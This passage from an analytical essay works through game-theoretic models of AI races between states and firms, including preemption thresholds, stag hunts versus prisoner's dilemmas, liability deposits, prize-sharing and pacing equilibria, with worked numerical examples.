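Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A state in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from following. Suppose AI is worth 2.5 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1, and the follower's is −2. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the expected payoffs are −19 and −20. Leading is better by 1 in both cases, although both states would be better off if neither deployed.

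If the follower gets nothing, the region's width is (1 − *a*)*C*/*a*, which is a quarter of the loss from catastrophe in this example. A catastrophe ten times worse therefore makes the region ten times as wide. The width appears to have the wrong sign in Proposition 3 of the revised paper, but the threshold formulas clearly make the survival threshold the higher one.

Even if a state ignored its rival and waited for the survival threshold, it would still deploy too early for the pair, because it would count only its own loss. A planner acting for both states would count *C* twice. The uncounted loss resembles the hazard externality in Gan's model. Tan's planner also leaves out people outside both states, so the right threshold for the world would be even higher. With more competitors, *C* still doesn't affect the decision, because it cancels between any two of them.

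Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race unless it prompted governments to change the payoffs. Such a disaster would raise each side's estimate of *C*, which cancels out of the preemption threshold. But it would probably also lower the estimated chance of alignment, which does affect that threshold. If both states revised that chance from 80 to 40 percent, the preemption threshold would double to 2.5, making them somewhat slower to deploy. The survival threshold for a catastrophe costing 10 would rise from 3.75 to 17.5, so the suicide region would still be much wider than before.

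The behaviour of the United States and China is weak evidence that the shared loss cancels out of their decisions. Governments would also accelerate if they thought the risk was small, or the prize large enough to make deployment worthwhile in itself. In either case they would be above the survival threshold, and would have considered the shared loss but found it outweighed.

### What waiting could change

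Tan's comparison assumes that if one state doesn't deploy now, the other will, with an equally risky system, so waiting has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. Yet in the same model, AI becomes safer with time. The chance of alignment after *t* years of safety research is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the speed at which researchers learn. With an invented *λ* of 0.5, the chance reaches 80 percent after about 3.2 years and 88 percent a year later.

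Suppose, then, that both states might wait that extra year, after which each would be equally likely to lead. AI is still worth 2.5.

| Cost of catastrophe | Deploy now | Rival deploys now | Both wait a year | Chance of the rival waiting that makes it worth holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | None is high enough |
| 10 | −1 | −2 | −0.6 | 71% |
| 100 | −19 | −20 | −11.4 | 12% |

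If a catastrophe would cause no loss, a state would deploy at once even if it knew that its rival would wait. With a loss of 10, it would hold back if it thought the rival was at least 71 percent likely to do the same, and with a loss of 100, a 12 percent chance would be enough. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal in these cases because holding back might prevent it. It makes no difference only when a state is certain that its rival is about to deploy. If both states are certain of this, both will deploy, and both beliefs will turn out to be correct.

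Tan writes that if inspections showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could again ask whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, even inside the suicide region. He expects this to change when the technology is nearly ready. A state that learned its rival was close could then rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat, much like the gambling laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

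The size of the loss from a catastrophe also affects the decision if the two systems differ in safety. Suppose a state's own hurried system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its more careful rival's has a 10 percent chance. Leading would add 10 percentage points of risk, so the value at which the state deploys rises to 2.5 if the loss is 10 and to 13.75 if the loss is 100. But if a state believes its own system is the safer one, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry.

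Roussel and colleagues build such a difference into their model, which is the main reason they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a state that waits always comes second. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win by luck, and its system is then certain to be safe. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses and keeps, say, a 30 percent chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10.5 percent. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more that 4.5-point reduction is worth to the state that pauses. How much a state can reduce the risk alone therefore depends on its chance of winning if it pauses.

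### Concave utility when the risks are equal

Tan's states have linear utility, so it might seem that more cautious ones would escape his argument. They would not, as long as leading and following carry the same risk, *d*. Whatever the shape of utility, leading has an expected utility of

(1 − *d*) × *u*(win) + *d* × *u*(catastrophe),

and following has the same expression with *u*(loss) in place of *u*(win). The difference is (1 − *d*) × [*u*(win) − *u*(loss)]. Concave utility changes the size of this difference, but it can't make losing better than winning, and the utility of catastrophe isn't in it.

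In the earlier worked example, a safe win left a side with 190 units, a safe loss left it with 10, and catastrophe was equivalent to being left with 0.01. With logarithmic utility and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe whether a side leads or follows, leading is worth 3.28 and following 0.92. If catastrophe is instead as bad as being left with 0.0001 units, both values fall by 0.92, so the advantage of leading stays at 2.36. The two values fall by exactly the same amount only if the money spent on deployment makes no difference to a side that is already ruined, which seems a reasonable assumption.

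When utility is very concave, this result holds only if following carries the same risk as racing. With a relative risk aversion of 2, following becomes the better choice once it lowers the risk from 20 to 19.9 percent. With logarithmic utility, following would remain worse even if it eliminated the risk, because losing the race safely leaves the follower with so much less than winning it.

### The comparison with a nuclear first strike

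During the Cold War, the prospect of mutual destruction was supposed to keep both sides from attacking. Tan argues that AI offers no such protection. A state that considers a nuclear first strike gains *V* if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability *a*, and suffers *C* from retaliation if it fails. If it doesn't strike, he assumes, the peace holds and its payoff is about zero. It therefore strikes only if *V* exceeds

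[*I* + (1 − *a*)*C*] / *a*.

This threshold rises with the harm from retaliation, steeply if the enemy can reliably strike back. If launching a strike does the attacker 1 unit of harm and has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to be worth 100 units if retaliation did 10 units of harm, and 910 if it did 100.

The formula is the same as the survival threshold for AI when the follower gets nothing. The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits, because Tan assumes that its rival also waits in the nuclear case but goes ahead in the AI case. A state that expected an imminent nuclear attack would not get zero by waiting. If its enemy's strike might fail and lead to the same mutual destruction, the expected damage would count equally against striking and waiting and so cancel, as it does for AI. Conversely, if AI rivals could count on each other to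 wait, the damage would deter them too. The important difference may therefore be that a nuclear power can wait without fear because it can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas under Tan's assumptions a state that loses the AI race cannot respond.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument for a general audience, adds that states race because they regard certain defeat as the worse outcome. The model doesn't depend on this assumption. Its follower still faces the same risk of catastrophe after accepting defeat, so even a state that considered extinction a thousand times worse than defeat would want to lead.

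### When only the careless team pays

The loss does deter racing if it falls only on the side that took the risk. In *To regulate or not*, teams compete over many rounds for a large final prize and smaller earnings along the way. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at speed *s*, but with probability *p* it has a disaster and loses everything it gained. The model follows a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating an equilibrium between two perfectly rational players.

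Take a race in which the final prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. Two safe teams split the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Per round of development, safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread. Against a safe team, an unsafe team wins the whole prize, and against another unsafe team it wins half. A safe team wins half against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe team. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safety pays better when ½ > *s*(1 − *p*) × 1½, or

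*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between these two values, unsafe development spreads even though all the teams would do better if they were all safe. The last column of the table shows how much higher the risk must be to deter unsafe development when five teams compete, since a single unsafe team can take the prize from the rest.

| Speed of unsafe teams | Safety is better for the group above | Safety spreads above, with two teams | With five teams |
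|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

Private losses therefore restrain careless teams only when disaster is very likely. The paper also recommends against restraining these teams when the risk is below the first value, on the grounds that faster innovation then outweighs the setbacks. That comparison includes only the developers' earnings, so it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would harm everyone else.

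The supplement to *To regulate or not* tests what happens when a disaster also destroys the gains of safe competitors. In a race for a large, near prize, this doesn't change how high the risk must be for safe teams to do better than unsafe ones, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. In a long race, where the earnings along the way matter most, sharing the disaster makes unsafe development more common. In one example, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have no chance of being caught, and precautions cost a quarter of each round's total earnings. A team that is always safe then does better than an unsafe one only if the risk is above 64 percent when disasters are private, and above 74 percent when they are shared. For a team that starts out safe and then copies its opponent, this threshold rises from 25 to 50 percent.

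This independently supports part of Tan's argument, because it comes from a model with different players and no deployment thresholds. If a careless team ruins only itself, careful teams keep their gains, but a shared disaster removes that reward for caution. However, the careful teams lose only what they have earned, so the supplement doesn't test what they would do if a disaster could also kill them.

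Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the teams in networks, again with private disasters. Little changes when every team has the same number of competitors, but unsafe development becomes much less common when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. In that case, influencing the few well-connected teams may be enough to shift the rest. This result is more relevant to an industry of many companies than to a contest between two states.

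### Making the leader pay

Tan argues that voluntary agreements to pause, on which he also disputes a RAND model of the race, would fail because they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes to change the payoffs in two ways. One is to make the leader liable for an extra cost, *P*, that the follower doesn't share. The preemption threshold then becomes

[*I* + (1 − *a*)*P*] / [*a*(1 − 2*f*)],

which rises with *P*. If the follower gets nothing, a liability of *C* brings the threshold up to the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the leader. A liability of 2*C* brings it up to the level at which deployment is worthwhile for both states together. Tan calls this the double liability rule. In the running example, where a catastrophe costs each state 10, a liability of 20 would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25.

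Tan accepts the objection that nobody could collect the money after human extinction, so he proposes collecting it in advance. Before deploying, a developer would have to place the money with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond (a security that pays out when a specified event occurs). The developer would lose the money if it deployed without a safety certificate from an independent body, whether or not a disaster followed. He argues that a penalty that discourages uncertified deployment would make both survivable and existential disasters less likely, because a developer can't tell beforehand which kind a misaligned system would cause.

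The reply deals with the timing problem, but it also changes the size of the deposit needed. The double liability rule assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be misaligned. Under the proposed trigger, an uncertified leader would lose it every time, so a smaller deposit would have the same effect. It would be 4 instead of 20 in the example, or 40 instead of 200 if each state lost 100 in a catastrophe.

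If *C* is the cost of human extinction, even the smaller sum might be far more than anyone could deposit, and Tan concedes that a deposit of 2*C* is impossible. He presents the rule as a target for large but survivable disasters and as a reason to demand as much as developers can afford. He also concedes that a leader might willingly give up its deposit for lasting dominance. The plan is also weaker when the competitors are states, as in his model, because no regulator has the authority to hold their money or refuse them a certificate.

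*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary mechanism that is meant to work without an outside enforcer and would be funded from the surplus created by the race. One aim is to spend that money on speeding up safety research, which would lower the survival threshold. If the chance of alignment in the running example rose from 80 to 90 percent, the suicide region would shrink from 1.25–3.75 to 1.11–2.22. The proposal takes the cancellation from Tan's model, so it isn't separate evidence that real competitors ignore the shared loss.

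### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a larger share, *f*. This raises the preemption threshold because a state has less to gain by coming first. The threshold reaches the level that is best for both states together when the follower's share is

(1 − *a*)*C* / [*I* + 2(1 − *a*)*C*].

In the example, this is 40 percent if each state loses 10 in a catastrophe, and 49 percent if each loses 100. With an equal split, neither state gains anything by leading, and each would prefer the other to pay for deployment. The loss from a catastrophe still cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Sharing the prize removes the reason to preempt, so each state can consider whether deployment is worth the risk.

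Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because he thinks the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, while those from catastrophe are neither. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is a reason to doubt that the losses from delay are recoverable, since people who die waiting for better medicine can't be brought back.

For companies, Tan suggests a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether companies would want to sign one. In its design, the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so no company has to fear being the only one to give money away.

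Suppose two companies don't yet know who is ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability, *m*, is 2. Without a pledge, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent. If they pledged the entire windfall, they would have nothing to race for, and both would take complete precautions. By the paper's formulas, each company would gain from the pledge as long as it considered the donation no more than 42 percent as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 1, the risk without a pledge is 42 percent, and the companies would gain even if they considered the donation 71 percent as bad as a disaster.

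In this model, more danger makes companies more willing to sign a pledge that binds everyone. The shared loss can cancel out of a company's choice between leading and following, but not out of its choice between a dangerous race and the pledge.

A leader may still want to join the pledge after learning that it is ahead. In the earlier example, raising the pledge from half the profits to 53 percent would be just enough to restore complete precautions, and both the leader and the laggard would be better off than without a pledge. A leader far enough ahead to win even with complete precautions has no such reason to join, because the pledge would cost it money without making it safer.

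## When does the shared loss make mutual restraint stable?

Tan's argument that the shared loss cancels out applies only to a side whose rival is about to deploy. If the rival might hold back, restraint can become the better choice once catastrophe is severe or likely enough, and several models give the threshold.

### How likely catastrophe must be

Suppose two sides each choose whether to build advanced AI. Each side's payoff is 0 if neither builds, *W* for a safe win, −*L* for a safe loss and −*D* for a catastrophe. A side that builds alone comes first, and if both build, each is equally likely to come first. Only the first system matters, so the probability of catastrophe, *d*, is the same whether one side builds or both do.

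If the rival holds back, a side that builds can expect (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. Holding back gives it 0, which is better when

*d* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above this threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Below it, each side does better by building AI, regardless of what the other does. The game is then usually a prisoner's dilemma, except that both sides may prefer a race to having no AI at all if the risk is very low and losing the race does little harm.

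| Cost of catastrophe | Stag hunt if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| As much as a win is worth | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

This threshold is the break-even risk for a side that is certain to win and would otherwise get a world without AI. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It falls to 5 percent if the alternative is instead an agreed share worth half as much as winning.

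The cost of losing, *L*, doesn't appear in the formula because the threshold assumes the rival doesn't build, and a side can lose only if its rival does. The cost to the United States of coming second to China, or the reverse, can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however high it is.

The harm from losing the race affects how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing does harm *L*, and building carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. Holding back is then better than building by *W* if the rival also holds back, but worse by 0.4(*W* + *L*) if the rival builds. If losing does no harm, a side should therefore hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 29 percent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 44 percent if losing is as bad as winning is good, and to 80 percent if losing is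 as bad as a catastrophe.

One objection is that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, which would put the threshold at 50 percent or higher. The winner might be able to shape the whole future according to its own values, and an ageing leader might see safe superintelligence as the difference between dying in a few years and living for centuries. One reply is that governments rarely base decisions on such possibilities, though the heads of AI companies might. That reply could weaken with time, because anyone who takes extinction by superintelligence seriously has similar grounds for taking much longer lives seriously. A better reply is that restraint may only postpone these benefits, which leaves much less to gain from building now.

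### Are two projects more dangerous than one?

The threshold assumes that a second project adds no risk. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines the case where it does. He considers two parties that can each start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting one is worth 1 to the party that starts it and nothing to the other. It also causes both parties an expected damage of *r*, which combines the probability of a disaster with its size.

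Two parties that both start get 1 − 2*r* each if the damage from their two projects adds up, and 1 − *r* each if it doesn't add up at all. The table applies his formulas to three levels of damage.

| Expected damage from one project | Damage adds up | Damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and are better off | Both start and are better off |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start and are better off |
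| 1.5 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

When damage adds up, a party's own project harms it equally whether or not the other party has started one. Each party therefore compares only that harm with its own benefit, and starts if *r* is below 1. When *r* is between one half and 1, both parties start even though both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is above 1, the harm to itself is enough reason for each party to hold back.

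If a second project adds no damage, a party whose rival has already started can get the benefit without making anything worse. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable if *r* is above 1. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between this case and one where each project adds the same damage. If a second project added half as much damage as the first, his payoffs would give a prisoner's dilemma for *r* between two thirds and 1 and a stag hunt between 1 and 2. Above 2, each party would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

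Which case is closer to the truth depends on why AI systems might escape control. If the cause were carelessness at individual companies, each additional company would add its own risk, as in Gan's model. But if either all systems built with current methods would be misaligned or none would, the first project would bring nearly all the danger.

Conitzer illustrates the second case with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one tenant's candle could burn down the whole house. If one tenant always lights candles, the other protects nobody by giving them up. Yet it would be strange for them to end up in this situation when both could do without candles. He suggests that they might have got used to small candles that never did any harm, then kept the habit when the shops had only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press on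 with self-improving systems because they have always pressed on with weaker ones. His payoffs can't show that the race began this way, but if it did, a clear change in expectations might be enough to stop it.

### A race that someone will win

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if both show restraint. AGI can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

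The country that comes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected loss *c* on both, which includes the harm from losing control of AI, misuse, and war between great powers.

Against a country at the baseline, acceleration raises the chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

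(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt when *c* is greater. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that stays at the baseline alone has a 30 percent chance of winning. Acceleration is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before the shared cost. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 30.

| Shared cost | Both at baseline | It accelerates alone | It alone stays at baseline | Both accelerate |
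|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

If the expected loss from catastrophe is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but if it is 30, each does better by staying at the baseline as long as the other does. The dividing line is 16. A 10 percent risk of catastrophe would be enough to reach it if the loss from a catastrophe were 160, or twice the gap between coming first and coming second.

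The value of coming second affects this threshold, because a country at the baseline may still lose the race. If coming second were worth nothing, acceleration would be worth 20 points instead of 16. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is always better by the same 16 points, because the rival has already imposed the full loss on both countries. Caution could be the best reply to an accelerating rival only if it made a country more likely to come first, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic.

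They also let the race continue over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody develops AGI, and both countries then collect a return on the AI they already have. If each country keeps the same pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when the baseline pace earns more per round than accelerating alone would, by at least

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

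In the example with a shared loss of 10, a developer must earn 0.67 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if it has a 50 percent chance. Intermediate returns support restraint only if slower development is more profitable until AGI arrives. If customers pay more for stronger models, these returns give developers another reason to accelerate.

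The threat of retaliation can help more. Suppose each country stays at the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. If intermediate returns are the same at every pace, the condition for mutual restraint becomes

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, the shared loss only has to exceed 1.6 instead of 16. A country that breaks the agreement is ahead in speed for one round, in which AGI will probably not arrive. After that, both countries accelerate, and the cheater has brought the shared loss on itself for no lasting advantage. If its rival took five rounds to notice, AGI would have a 41 percent chance of arriving while the cheater was still ahead, and the shared loss would have to exceed about 6.6.

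The report gives no estimate of *A*, *B* or *c*, so despite its title it doesn't establish that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also note that the game would change if two accelerating countries caused more danger than one, or if a country could profit by copying the leader. Accidents might slow a hasty developer by turning the public against it. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. If only one considers the shared loss high enough to justify restraint, the other will accelerate regardless, and the cautious country's best response is to accelerate too.

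Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China in a single-round game in which both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse, but existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

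### When a lone pause reduces the risk

In the RAND model, a country that stays at the baseline alone doesn't make anyone safer. Roussel and colleagues allow for a state that pauses, wins anyway and builds a safe system. In their model, the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and *σ* is technological uncertainty. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, which gives it an extra 0.15 in capability over a state that pauses. If the two are otherwise level, a lone racer wins 82 percent of the time when *σ* is 0.1 and 68 percent of the time when *σ* is 0.2.

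Let *P* be a state's chance of winning, *w* the winner's advantage and *C* the cost of catastrophe, measured in safe wins. Let *s* be the state's own safety level and *s*′ its rival's, each equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. The state's expected utility is

*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)[*s*′(1 − *w*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*].

Each bracket contains the value of one side's win, which is the benefit if the system is safe minus the loss if it isn't. The next table gives the results for level states when the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1.

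| Cost of catastrophe | Pause if rival pauses | Race if rival pauses | Pause if rival races | Race if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, each state does better by racing, whether its rival races or pauses. If it is four times as bad, each state does best by copying its rival. If it is ten times as bad, pausing is better even if the rival races, because the chance of preventing a catastrophe by winning safely outweighs the greater chance of losing.

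Two formulas give the points at which the best choice changes. In both, *s* is the safety level of a race, *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *Q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A pause is the best reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ [*w*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1,

and the best reply to a race when

*C* ≥ [*sw*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

Each state has its own *Q*, so there are four thresholds in all. For level states, they reduce to two.

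| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A pause is the best reply to a pause above | A pause is the best reply to a race above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one state always wins. A higher *σ* only makes the contest more random, as lower decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

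The combinations of best replies produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1, equally capable states move from Preemption to Trust when the shared loss reaches 1.6, and from Trust to Safe Harmony when it reaches 8.9. A gap in capability changes this pattern, as the following figures from the same formulas show.

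| Leader's advantage in capability | Both pausing is stable above | Both racing is stable below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A larger gap between the states makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause, because it has little chance of winning if both do. The leader becomes easier to persuade, because it will probably win anyway. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the loss from catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, but the laggard races until the loss reaches 3.6 times that value. Between these thresholds, the states are in Subversion. Above the higher threshold, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other, because the laggard can be sure that pausing is in the leader's own interest.

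The thresholds also depend on an assumption that safety and speed trade off one for one, so cutting the risk of racing from 15 percent to 5 percent would also cut the extra speed to a third. For level states, the loss at which pausing becomes the best reply to a pause would then rise from 1.6 to 2.9, while the loss at which pausing becomes the best reply to racing would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. A real state might gain a lot of speed for a little risk, or a little speed for a lot of risk, and the model gives no evidence about which is more likely.

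Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and to the safety institutes several governments have since founded. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. These are signs of greater concern, but people may be more concerned because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because it would be worse. The model fixes the likelihood at 15 percent and varies only how bad a catastrophe would be. Polls and new institutes also don't show whether a government would value avoiding catastrophe as much as one safe win or as much as ten. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also compete at home, and a party facing an election may care more about the next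 few years than about the country's long-term interest.

### Slowing down together over time

Companies can change their speed as they watch each other, so a decision to hold back need not be permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence.

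A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, *β*, with its rival's. The firms are racing if both advance at speed 1, and pacing if both keep exactly to the safety threshold by advancing at speed *g*.

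The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold equally valuable to the firms.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two values | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* from its own progress but avoids a loss of (1 − *g*)*β* from its rival's. If the hazard is lower than the difference between these two amounts, a race is worth more than pacing. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a race by going at full speed, so permanent pacing can't be stable.

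A firm that slows down against a rival that never does loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*. But if the firm is ahead, its own capability determines the danger, so it can eliminate the hazard by keeping to the safety threshold until the rival catches up. When the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this short slowdown is worth more than the lead it sacrifices, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

In one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, rescaled to years, full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year, a rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent, firms discount the future by 30 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as capability can. Pacing is possible if the effective hazard is at least 5 percent a year, and permanent racing is impossible if it is above 10 percent. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 1 and 2 percent,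 because pacing would reduce the firms' growth much less.

Fiercer competition can make pacing easier to sustain. If a rival's progress lowered profits by 18 percent a year instead of 10 percent, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 1 percent instead of 5 percent. Two firms that mostly take customers from each other gain little when both race, and each knows that if it speeds up, the other will respond at once.

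Between the two values, whether a firm holds back depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at the safety threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up and then joins the race, its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing immediately. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival were going to pace after catching up.

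Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the firms would have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while the danger continued. With the yearly values above and a constant hazard of 9 percent, firms that are level with each other would rather race than wait more than about 15 months. An industry can therefore be dangerous enough to make pacing stable but too far ahead of safety for the firms to start pacing.

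This assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that build models internally and deploy them after a delay, so that a rival can't see the latest progress. A firm could then race in secret for the length of the delay and have a lasting lead by the time its rival found out and began to race too. The table shows the longest delay at which pacing can remain stable, using the same yearly values and a constant hazard.

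| Hazard per year above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing is never stable |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

These delays seem long because the example assumes a slow pace. If profits, discounting and the hazard all moved ten times as fast, the three delays would shrink to about one, three and seven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

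The model favours restraint by including a speed at which there is no danger, but it also discourages restraint by assuming that firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace even when the hazard was lower. Gan's model has no safe speed, and one laboratory's restraint leaves most of the risk in place.

### How much trust restraint needs

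The case for a stag hunt between states rests on more than loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that advocates of a race make: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. It then argues that these assumptions, if true, would make a race extremely dangerous. A nuclear power about to lose its ability to deter an attack might bomb or sabotage its rival's data centres. A system that could defeat another superpower's army could also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Even a system under control would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

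War would add to the shared loss, and the end of democracy at home would reduce the value of winning. With either effect, a lower risk of catastrophe is enough to make the game a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and conclude that each state would race only if it expected the other to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing would bring smaller benefits and greater costs than its supporters believe, and that cooperation is therefore in each side's own interest. In RAND's terms, their argument implies a lower *A* − *B* and a higher *c*. Both claims favor cooperation, but the first partly weakens the second, because a rival would have less reason to start a war to prevent a victory that would not be decisive.

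Katzke and Futerman claim that mutual restraint could be stable even if verification were far from perfect. In their illustrative game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival nothing. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11 percent likely to do so. But they also describe a case in which the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 percent risk of losing control, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as extinction, building is the safer choice, and the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The thresholds differ because the first example makes mutual restraint far better than any other outcome, while the second makes defeat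 as bad as catastrophe, as many advocates of a race believe it would be.

Critics of an agreement can accept that the game is a stag hunt and still object that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word. Abraham and colleagues agree that shared incentives aren't enough. The United States and China would also need ways to verify each other's commitments, because retaliation can't deter cheating that nobody detects.

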